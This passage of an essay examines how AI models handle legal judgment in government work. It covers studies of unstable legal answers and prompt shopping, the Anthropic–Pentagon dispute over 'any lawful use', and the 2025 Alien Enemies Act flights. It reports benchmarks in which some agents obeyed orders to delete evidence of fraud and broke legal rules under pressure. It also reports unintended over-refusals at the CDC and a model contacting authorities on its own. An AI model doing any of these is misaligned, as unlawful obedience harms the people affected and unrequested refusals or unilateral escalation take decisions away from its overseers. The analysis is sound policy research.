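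Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as the law students did. They conclude that it was probably a worse judge than the professionals, unless students make better judges. This weakness matters less for government AI, which would do the work of an official. We want judges to develop the law, and sometimes to soften it, but an official who ignores a precedent because he dislikes the result is doing the court's job. The students' habit of following precedent is closer to what an agency needs.

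The habit is dangerous when the law itself is bad. Posner and Saran argue that judges who bend rules can avoid absurd or unpopular outcomes and so keep the public's confidence. A leader who takes power through a series of formally valid decrees would benefit from an AI that checks each decree against the text but ignores what the decrees are leading to. The habit also persisted when Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider consequences. The model reached the same verdict as before and added policy reasons for it.

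### Asking the same question again

The car accident has a fairly clear answer, at least in Wyoming, but in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) looked for questions without one. They collected 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, and had a model condense each into five paragraphs with new names and equally strong arguments for both sides. They then asked three leading 2024 models each question twenty times, with identical wording and settings that should remove most randomness.

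A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its twenty answers named a different winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. One free-speech case depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and all three models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it did not.

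Suppose the detention AI is unstable in this way and favours the detainees in 14 of every 20 runs. If it considers each of the forty people separately, it will on average keep 28 in the country and fly out 12, although their legal claims are identical. Designers can prevent this by having the AI decide the question once, perhaps by a majority of many runs, and apply the result to everyone. That would treat the detainees equally, but it would not make the answer correct or stop an official from running the question repeatedly in private and keeping the answer he likes. Twenty runs of GPT-4o produced both answers on more than two-fifths of the questions.

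Changing the wording of the question gives such an official even more chances. In a case about whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means. He reasoned that a model trained on so much text would reflect how people use the word. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that reasoning on 138 insurance disputes. They asked 15 models about each dispute in nine wordings, such as whether the policy covered the claim, whether it did not, and whether the model agreed with a statement that it did. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute.

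Some of the wordings would confuse many people too, such as asking whether someone disagrees that a person is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a test by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes and found that the answers varied considerably with the wording. They warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rewords the question until they get the answer they want.

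The researchers also compared the models' answers with a survey of more than 1,300 Americans. GPT-4 came closest, matching the majority view in 83 per cent of disputes once the researchers had chosen the most favourable cut-off for its answers. A program that always answered "covered" would have matched the majority view in 61 per cent.

These figures are mostly out of date. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because Newsom's argument was about what a model learns from text. GPT-5 did much better in a small test of rewording. Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy, and it still followed the law every time. We would learn more from repeating the split appeals with current models, since rewording a question is most likely to change the answer when the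 arguments are close, which is also when an official has most reason to try it.

### When the person giving orders wants another answer

An official who can supply the facts and the legal theory doesn't have to reword a question to influence a model's answer. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models as lawyers in consultations that ran over several turns, and checked their advice against court records as well as the client's account. The models often adopted the client's version of events and built legal support for it, which the researchers call "professionally packaged error". This advice would have scored well on a test that measured only whether it answered the client's concerns. A government AI would usually get its first account of the facts, and sometimes its only one, from the agency that wants to act.

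Misleading legal authority can have a similar effect. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), accuracy on a set of legal questions fell from 35.7 to 14.8 per cent as researchers gave the models more misleading material. Accuracy on medical questions fell less, from 65.2 to 50.5 per cent. Larger models gained more from sound sources but were more easily misled by unsound ones. The large and small models came from different developers and differed in other ways too, so size may not fully explain this result. Still, the pattern makes sense, since training a model to use the documents it receives also makes it more likely to rely on a bad one.

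The Justice Department's 2002 opinion on interrogation was official in form but wrong about "severe pain". An AI that completely trusted government legal opinions would in effect be following the executive-reading rule, but one that ignored them would lose useful advice, because most are probably sound. Testers could check whether a model avoids both mistakes by giving it pairs of genuine and doctored memoranda and measuring how often it rejects only the doctored one.

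An AI can also know the law and break it. *ScrapeBench* (2026) asked AI agents to collect data from websites that prohibited automated collection, either in their terms of service or in a standard file listing pages that programs should avoid. Under neutral instructions, which didn't press them to break any rule, the agents complied less than 5 per cent of the time. Breaching a website's terms is much less serious than an illegal deportation, and it isn't always unlawful. But the own-judgment rule works only if the AI checks whether a task is legal, and the prohibitions rarely stopped these agents.

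*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI agents in a scenario where a company's chief executive told them to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. The researchers ran it ten times with each model. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, and DeepSeek v3.2 refused once. Grok-4 obeyed in half of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 refused consistently, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities.

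A boss's order to delete evidence of a violent crime is close to manifestly unlawful, so obeying it has little to do with a lack of legal skill. Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024 and is older than several of the models that obeyed. The differences between models seem to depend more on how developers trained them than on how capable they are. A government choosing among suppliers could therefore pick an obedient model without accepting a weaker one.

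Less dramatic pressure can also lead models to break rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as chatbots that handle a company's purchasing under legal rules. Financial incentives, demands from managers, news of what others had got away with and pressure from employees each caused large failures to comply. Writing the legal rule into the chatbot's standing instructions was not enough to prevent them. Stating the penalty could make matters worse, because the model might then weigh it against the gain and conclude that breaking the rule was worthwhile. Designers who want government AI to obey injunctions should probably not explain the duty by listing the fines for contempt.

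Refusals are easy to count, but the results of *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of simulated military decisions, suggest that they are a poor measure of whether an AI follows the law. An earlier study, described in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), used this measure when it gave models unlawful targeting orders. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, but a model's refusal rate did little to predict whether it obeyed the law of war in the scenarios it accepted. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which put 519 questions drawn from American military law and doctrine to 21 models, also found systematic failures.

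Wrongful refusals can also lead to deaths, so a useful test would mix lawful and unlawful orders that look alike and count how often the model refuses lawful ones and obeys unlawful ones. It would also need orders that are lawful in form but serve an unlawful plan, which are much harder to write.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Legal pressure on an AI can go unnoticed, as it did at one federal agency. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, arrived in early 2025 at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds museums, films and research. The two men gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The department cancelled more than 1,400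 grants on the basis of the answers.

ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the film explored an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". It also flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an inclusive experience for visitors, and a study of how the plastics industry influenced city governments. Its analysis of the study was little more than "#DEI".

In May 2026 a federal court held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for their connection to disfavoured ideas, and had denied equal protection by cancelling grants because they mentioned a particular race or sex. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided context for its decisions. The court replied that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional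 purposes" because officials had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion.

Nobody asked ChatGPT a legal question, so this should not be counted as a failure of legal reasoning. A librarian could lawfully ask whether a book relates to diversity. The constitutional violation came from what officials did with the answers, and an AI that sorts descriptions one at a time may never learn why they are being sorted. An AI under the own-judgment rule would have needed to find out why the staff wanted the list, work out that the plan was probably unconstitutional and stop. Few of the experiments test anything like this, since most state the legal issue or at least show the model the illegal act.

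The case also shows the drawback of waiting for a court. If an AI running the grants programme had followed a rule that let it carry on until a court ordered otherwise, it would have cancelled the grants in 2025, and the court would not have found the violation until the following year. But the ruling gave the grant recipients a public finding that the government had broken the law, which a refusal by ChatGPT could not have given them.

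Officials cannot blame a machine for a decision they adopt. The court had no reason to consider the reverse situation, in which an AI refuses an order and its agency disowns the refusal. If the agency chose the AI and let it refuse, a citizen could argue that the refusal was also the government's act. A soldier left without support because an AI misread the law of war might make the same argument.

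### Many models, one reading

Acting only when several models agree helps guard against a single model's mistakes if the models' mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time will both be wrong in only 4 per cent of cases if they err independently. If they always err together, both will be wrong in 20 per cent of cases, so consulting the second model adds no protection.

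In the split appeals, GPT-4o agreed with the actual court on 53.9 per cent of answers and Claude 3.5 on 52.9 per cent, barely better than chance. The two models agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time, compared with about half if their answers had been unrelated. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may explain this, or that the five-paragraph summaries favoured one side on some questions. The second explanation would make the agreement less worrying, though a government agency might also give its AI a biased summary.

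*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained bar examiners in Thailand and 26 models marked the same 15 exam answers. The examiners and models largely agreed where the marking regulations were explicit, but where the regulations did not address a point, the examiners split two to one between two reasonable readings. Twenty-two models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and only one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the minority reading.

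One examiner in three held a view that was almost absent among the models. In a courtroom, that examiner could have written a dissent, which a later court might have adopted. The researchers also note that choosing a model for its agreement with a panel of humans automatically selects the majority's reading. A government that chose its AI this way could truthfully report high accuracy while removing a respectable interpretation of the law from every office at once.

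*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) traces part of the problem to the question the model is asked. Asking for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", as Judge Newsom did, assumes that there is one correct answer. When competent readers disagree, it would be more honest for the AI to report both readings and how much support each has. But someone still has to decide whether the plane leaves, and the own-judgment rule gives that decision to the AI.

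If the models all read every statute the same way, they would still help two armed forces avoid a standoff. But an error would go unchallenged inside the government, and a person who learned how to mislead one model could probably mislead them all.

### What better models would and would not fix

Researchers can check some legal predictions against what later happens. New York law requires judges to base bail only on the risk that a defendant will flee. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a statistical model predicted that risk better than judges did. Following its predictions could have cut jailing by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Researchers could check the model by looking at whether defendants returned to court. They have no such event for checking an AI's reading of the hearing statute, so they have to compare it with a court's ruling,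 an expert's opinion or the answer that the designers of an experiment had in mind, and each of those can be wrong.

Predictions of what courts will do are at least easier to check, but GPT-4o's were poor. Posner and Saran asked it how many of 25 judges would uphold the war-crimes conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. In the two versions where the precedent supported the conviction, 40 per cent of the real judges upheld it in one and 100 per cent in the other. Only about eight judges saw each version, so these percentages are rough, but the model clearly missed how much the officer's remorse mattered to them. Other models have done better in narrower fields. Posner and Saran cite a 2022 study in which models outperformed human experts at predicting the outcomes of Brazilian federal appeals.

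The experiments also leave out much of what makes a crisis hard. The war-crimes appeal came with agreed facts and briefs from both sides. During an attempted coup, the AI might have only one side's account of the emergency, a decree that no court has interpreted and a few minutes to act. A model could score perfectly on thousands of ordinary cases without ever having been tested on a case like this. Testers can simulate such crises, but lawyers will disagree about the right answers, and may disagree most about the most important scenarios.

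Better models have already weakened the objection that an AI will misread a clear rule. Random variation is also shrinking, and designers can reduce it further by recording a single decision for each legal question. Better models seem less likely to fix susceptibility to pressure, because it depends on what developers reward in training, and a more capable model can build a more convincing case for whatever its user wants. Errors shared across models could become more common as developers train on the same texts and select for agreement with the same experts.

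A court's authority rests on procedure as well as correct answers, so greater accuracy would not give an AI that authority. Posner and Saran doubt that voters or politicians would tolerate a machine judge they could not influence through appointments or other means.

A record of reliably spotting illegal transfers in tests could still justify giving an AI a more limited power. The AI might hold the Saturday flight for a few hours, send both sides' arguments to a duty judge, and then do what the judge ordered. A false alarm would usually delay the agency, while a correct alarm could keep forty people from being sent abroad without a hearing. The AI would need to be good at noticing serious legal doubts, an ability that is easier to test than the ability to resolve them.

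## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026: who interprets "any lawful use"

A government can also handle legal judgment in the contract instead of in the model. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership began insisting that AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses of its Claude models, whether or not they were lawful. The dispute reached two federal courts, but nobody asked either court to decide what "lawful" meant.

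### Two exclusions and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter a model or switch it off once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

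The Pentagon accepted this arrangement at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new platform, it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

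Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

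### What each side feared

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Michael cited a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Maduro.

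The phone call is the most worrying part of this account, since no commander wants to wait for a company to answer the phone during a missile attack. But Anthropic was offering the call as a way around a ban, and without it the Pentagon would have had less freedom. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designations, that he had no objection to the use the executive had questioned.

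Amodei said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, later told an appeals court that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a customer who distrusts a product can stop buying it.

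The Pentagon's broader worry about unexpected refusals has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The refusals were unintended, and a similar mistake could be much more serious on a battlefield.

### Why exclude something that is already illegal?

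In Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, the law professor Michael Dorf asked why Anthropic needed to exclude mass surveillance and autonomous weapons by name, since a contract limited to lawful uses arguably rules out both already. He argued that mass surveillance is illegal, and that autonomous weapons would currently do so little to protect civilians that using them would probably violate international law. His short answer was that Anthropic was right not to trust the Pentagon to read the law correctly.

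To illustrate how such a misreading could happen, suppose an agency buys phone-location records from commercial brokers and has an AI list everyone who attended a series of protests, with their home addresses and employers. The agency's lawyers advise that officials need no warrant for data that anyone can buy. Civil liberties lawyers would say that the government is buying data the Constitution forbids it to take without a warrant. No court has decided the question.

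A lawful-use clause lets the agency interpret the law first, and in this case probably nobody else would review its interpretation. The developer cannot see the prompts, and the people on the list don't know that it exists. Anyone who suspects it and sues may be found to lack standing, as in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), where the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a foreign intelligence programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their own communications. Even a developer that found out might have to keep working, since standard federal contracts require this while a dispute is pending. Unless somebody outside the agency can contest its interpretation, the clause works like the executive-reading rule, and a secret legal opinion like those of 2002 would be enough to satisfy it.

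If a contract explicitly excludes mass surveillance of Americans, the agency's lawyers can't defend the list of protesters just by finding a gap in a statute. They have to explain why the list is not mass surveillance, though they might still argue that a few thousand people are not a "mass". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the Pentagon would have applied the exclusion to itself, in private. The exclusion would mainly have helped officials inside the Pentagon, who could have pointed to a plain breach of contract without first having to win an argument about constitutional law.

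Amodei thought that the law had fallen behind, so some dangerous surveillance might be legal. Dorf's puzzle instead starts from the view that the feared uses are illegal, though he accepts that they could be legal in some circumstances. Dorf also describes the change that makes Amodei's view plausible. When Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programmes in 2013, the government was collecting far more data than its employees could examine. If an analyst needed an hour to review one person's records, reviewing 300 million people once a year would take 150,000 full-time analysts. AI can do that work without any change in the law.

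If Amodei is right, an AI would allow surveillance that Congress has failed to prohibit whether it waited for court orders or read the statutes perfectly. Only a new law or a separate restriction would stop that surveillance.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's exclusions should have restricted the Pentagon very little. Dorf infers from the Pentagon's refusal to accept them that officials wanted both uses. Officials may instead have objected to a supplier setting terms at all, or expected repeated disputes over what counts as "mass" surveillance.

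OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon rejected all such terms on principle. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI says the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic may have defined these uses differently, and a restriction that applies only to unlawful surveillance would add little to a lawful-use clause.

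### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth relied on two laws. It challenged one designation before Lin in San Francisco. Congress assigned challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction that suspended the first designation and the government-wide ban on Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges, quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. As MeriTalk explained, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies.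 Military contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

The final rulings went the same way. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. The law behind the first designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after it, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

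On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" to mean deliberate subversion and deceit. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

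Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors on their non-Pentagon work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

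Both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier. Neither had to decide whether a particular surveillance programme or weapon would be lawful, and neither Lin's ruling nor the D.C. Circuit's changed whether mass surveillance is legal. If the Pentagon gave the protest list to an AI under the court-order rule, neither court's orders would require the AI to stop.

An AI that handled the Pentagon's purchasing, by contrast, would have clear instructions to treat the first designation as void and apply the second. It could comply with both courts, because the D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The courts' reasons are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was retaliating against criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to a refused contract term. An AI that also had to adopt the judges' reasoning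 would have to choose between these accounts of the same week in February, which is a practical reason to tie state AI to orders instead of opinions.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect which rules developers are willing to build into their models. Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". But a developer would also use training to make a model refuse illegal orders. On the majority's reading, a secretary could argue that a company doing this is manipulating its product to deny a function. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

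The judges were not considering a law-following model, and a later court might treat one differently. Still, the court-order rule would be easier to defend than the own-judgment rule. A model that stops when an injunction forbids an operation does not block anything the Pentagon was entitled to do. If it stopped because of its own reading of a statute, it might be blocking a lawful operation, and its developer would have to defend that reading against the Pentagon. A developer would be much safer if Congress required the court-order rule.

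### What the developers' documents say

Developers' model specifications and customer policies give the first legal judgment to different people, and sometimes to the model.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers legitimacy as well as legality. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether its holders act openly. Claude therefore makes the first judgment about legitimacy. A court's ruling would be strong evidence, because a leader who defies courts is escaping one of those checks, but would not automatically settle the matter.

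This approach could work where the law does not address a question or a leader has captured the courts. But it shares the main weakness of the own-judgment rule, which is that outsiders cannot easily check a model's view of what is legitimate. It also may not apply to the models the Pentagon used, because Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

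The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say more simply that models must not engage in illegal activity, including when they act as agents. The Model Spec says that working out which laws apply is often complex, but gives no procedure for deciding between an agency's lawyers and their critics. In practice, the model would have to decide first, and OpenAI could later change the model's behaviour through training.

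OpenAI's July 2026 principles for national security work leave much more of the decision to people. The company decides which government uses to support, and accountable governments make the hard choices about force and privacy within the law. OpenAI will not support using AI to break the laws that govern public authority or to get around elections and required oversight. That would cover many steps in an AI-enabled coup, if the company recognised them in time.

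The definition of mass domestic surveillance is less protective than it first appears. It includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so an agency might avoid that part by limiting the protest list to certain cities and having its lawyers authorise it in writing. The definition also covers retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, which might still apply, but only if somebody could show why the agency wanted the list.

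OpenAI also rules out systems that decide by themselves whether a person meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention. Under this rule, the AI in charge of the Saturday flight could not conclude that the forty detainees had no right to a hearing and put them on the plane. A human would have to decide and take responsibility. It is less clear whether the AI could decide by itself to refuse to load the plane, since that too would affect the detainees' liberty and legal status.

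OpenAI expects its decisions about particular uses to build up a body of "case law", which it promises to share within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. The comparison with courts is generous, because a citizen who ended up on the protest list would have no right to read these precedents, argue against them or appeal. The process may still make OpenAI more consistent, and the company says it is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI.

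| Document | Who makes the first judgment | What a court can add |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause | The customer's lawyers | A binding ruling, if someone affected finds out and can sue |
| Anthropic's two exclusions | The customer, applying the company's terms | A ruling on breach of contract, if the company finds out |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model | Strong evidence of what is legitimate |
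| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | A clearer statement of the law the model must follow |
| OpenAI's national security principles | The company, for each kind of use | A ruling on the law, and oversight that OpenAI offers to support |

None of these documents adopts the court-order rule. The table also shows that much depends on who can see what the AI is doing. In classified work, a company can approve or reject a kind of use in advance but may never learn what the customer did afterwards.

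### Whether a company should judge the government

Trump complained that Anthropic wanted the military to obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the objection more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Neither voters nor Congress can remove Amodei from his job, whereas voters can replace a president and Congress can cut a budget.

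Anthropic's defenders can reply that declining to supply a service is different from ruling on the law. A court that forbids surveillance binds the whole agency, whichever software it uses. Anthropic's exclusions applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could have used another company's model or built its own. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. Lin treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its supplier as undisputed, but rejected the punishment that went far beyond choosing another one.

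This reply is convincing while customers have alternatives. If three companies made every capable model and all three adopted the same exclusion, the effect would be close to a ban that no legislature had passed. The reply is also weaker when a supplier can withdraw a system that soldiers already depend on. Terms agreed in advance largely avoid this problem, because the Pentagon can refuse them before it builds anything around the model.

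The objection has more force against a model that refuses orders on its own reading of the law. A contract can exclude autonomous weapons without anyone deciding whether they are legal. But such a model has to decide whether each order is legal, so the government could fairly say that the firm that trained it was judging the government's conduct. The government could not say this of a model that only obeyed court orders.

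But the Pentagon's preferred clause has the opposite fault, since it lets the government judge its own conduct. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to send an inspector general its legal reasoning for each new kind of domestic use and records of what the AI did. OpenAI's principles already recommend audit logs and access for government oversight officials in high-risk work. For surveillance, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could provide the advance court check that Abu Zubaydah lacked. It already reviews some surveillance requests in secret, though its judges usually hear only from the government.

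## United States, 2025–26: what happened when courts ordered the executive to stop

Court review protects people only if the executive obeys the court. On Saturday 15 March 2025, the United States government flew two planeloads of detainees, most of them Venezuelans, out of Texas while a federal judge in Washington was deciding whether to forbid it. The case is close to the hypothetical Saturday flight, except that this judge did order the government to stop. Most of the passengers still ended up in a prison in El Salvador.

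### Two orders in one evening

The day before the flights, President Trump had signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a war or an invasion. The proclamation declared that a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was invading the United States with help from Venezuela's government. Officials began driving detainees to an airport hours before the White House published it. Five detainees, all of whom denied belonging to the gang, sued at 1:12 a.m. after their lawyers heard about the plan.

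The case went to Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who later recounted the day in *J.G.G., et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al.* (2025). At 9:40 a.m. he barred the government from removing the five plaintiffs for 14 days, and officials kept them off the flights. Their lawyers then asked him to protect everyone else in the same position, and he set a hearing for that afternoon.

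| Washington time | In court | The two planes |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | The hearing begins | On the ground in Texas |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns so that the government's lawyer can find out whether removals are under way | Take off at about 5:25 and 5:45 |
| 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg gives a spoken order | In the air and, according to the government, outside American airspace |
| 7:25 p.m. | Boasberg issues a written order | Still in the air |
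| 8:37 p.m. | The government gives notice that it will appeal | In Honduras, after landing at 7:37 and 8:10 |
| After midnight | The government asks the appeals court for a stay | In El Salvador |

When the hearing resumed at six, the government's lawyer said he still had no flight details to share. Boasberg provisionally certified a class, which let the five detainees sue on behalf of everyone the government wanted to remove solely under the proclamation. He then told the lawyer that any class member on a plane had to come back to the United States. He left the method to the government, which could turn the planes around or keep the passengers on board after landing.

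The written order was shorter. It began "As discussed in today's hearing" and prohibited the government from "removing" members of the class for 14 days. It did not mention planes or bringing anyone back.

The planes stayed in Honduras for several hours before flying on to El Salvador. Salvadoran officials refused to accept the women on board or a Nicaraguan man, so the Americans flew them back to the United States, which shows that returning passengers was practical. The Americans handed over most of the others, who spent about four months in the prison. A White House official said 137 people were removed under the proclamation.

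### What "removing" meant

On the Monday, a government lawyer told Boasberg that "oral statements are not injunctions". The government also argued that it had obeyed the written order, because it read "removing" people as taking them out of the country. Both planes had left American airspace before 7:25, so on that reading the passengers had already been removed, and the order did not mention handing them to another government.

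Judge Justin Walker of the D.C. Circuit gave a more careful version of the argument. According to Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry*, Walker accepted that the spoken order bound the government as soon as Boasberg gave it. But he concluded that a narrower written order replaced it forty minutes later. The government had kept everyone on board during those forty minutes, so in his view it had violated neither order.

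Walker's reading is hard to reconcile with the circumstances. Boasberg had just certified a class to protect people who might already be in the air. If Walker was right, Boasberg gave up protecting them within the hour, without telling anyone, in an order that opened by referring back to the hearing.

The Justice Department lawyers handling the case did not read the order that way. At 6:48 one of them emailed the agencies that the judge had ordered them "to return anyone in the air". At 7:18 he asked them to confirm that nobody covered by the order would leave the planes on landing, "to avoid contempt". But two of his superiors, Todd Blanche and Emil Bove, were advising the Department of Homeland Security that it could hand the passengers over, and Kristi Noem, then its head, relied on their advice. One of the lawyers handling the case learned of that advice only around midnight, as the planes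 were arriving in El Salvador.

Under the executive-reading rule, an AI in charge of the transfer would have received opposite readings of the order from the same department on the same evening. It would presumably have followed the more senior lawyers, as Noem did. Asking the judge seems to have been a simple alternative. His chambers had been in regular email contact with the government's lawyers that day, and he later noted that they would have had a quick answer to any question about the order.

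An AI under the court-order rule would have done better only if it had the spoken order as well as the written one. If it had read only the written order, it might have reached Walker's conclusion on its own. A feed of court records should therefore include what judges say from the bench.

Designers also have to decide what the AI does when an order is unclear. Criminal contempt law is a poor guide because it resolves doubt about the order's meaning in favour of the accused, as it should when the accused might go to prison. To convict, a court must find beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear and reasonably specific and that the person wilfully violated it. An AI that keeps passengers on a parked plane cannot be sent to prison, so its designers can resolve the doubt the other way. Whenever the narrower reading would allow something irreversible, the AI could follow the broader one.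 It would then ask the judge which reading is correct, and the passengers in Honduras would have waited a little longer for the answer.

### An order that was wrong and still binding

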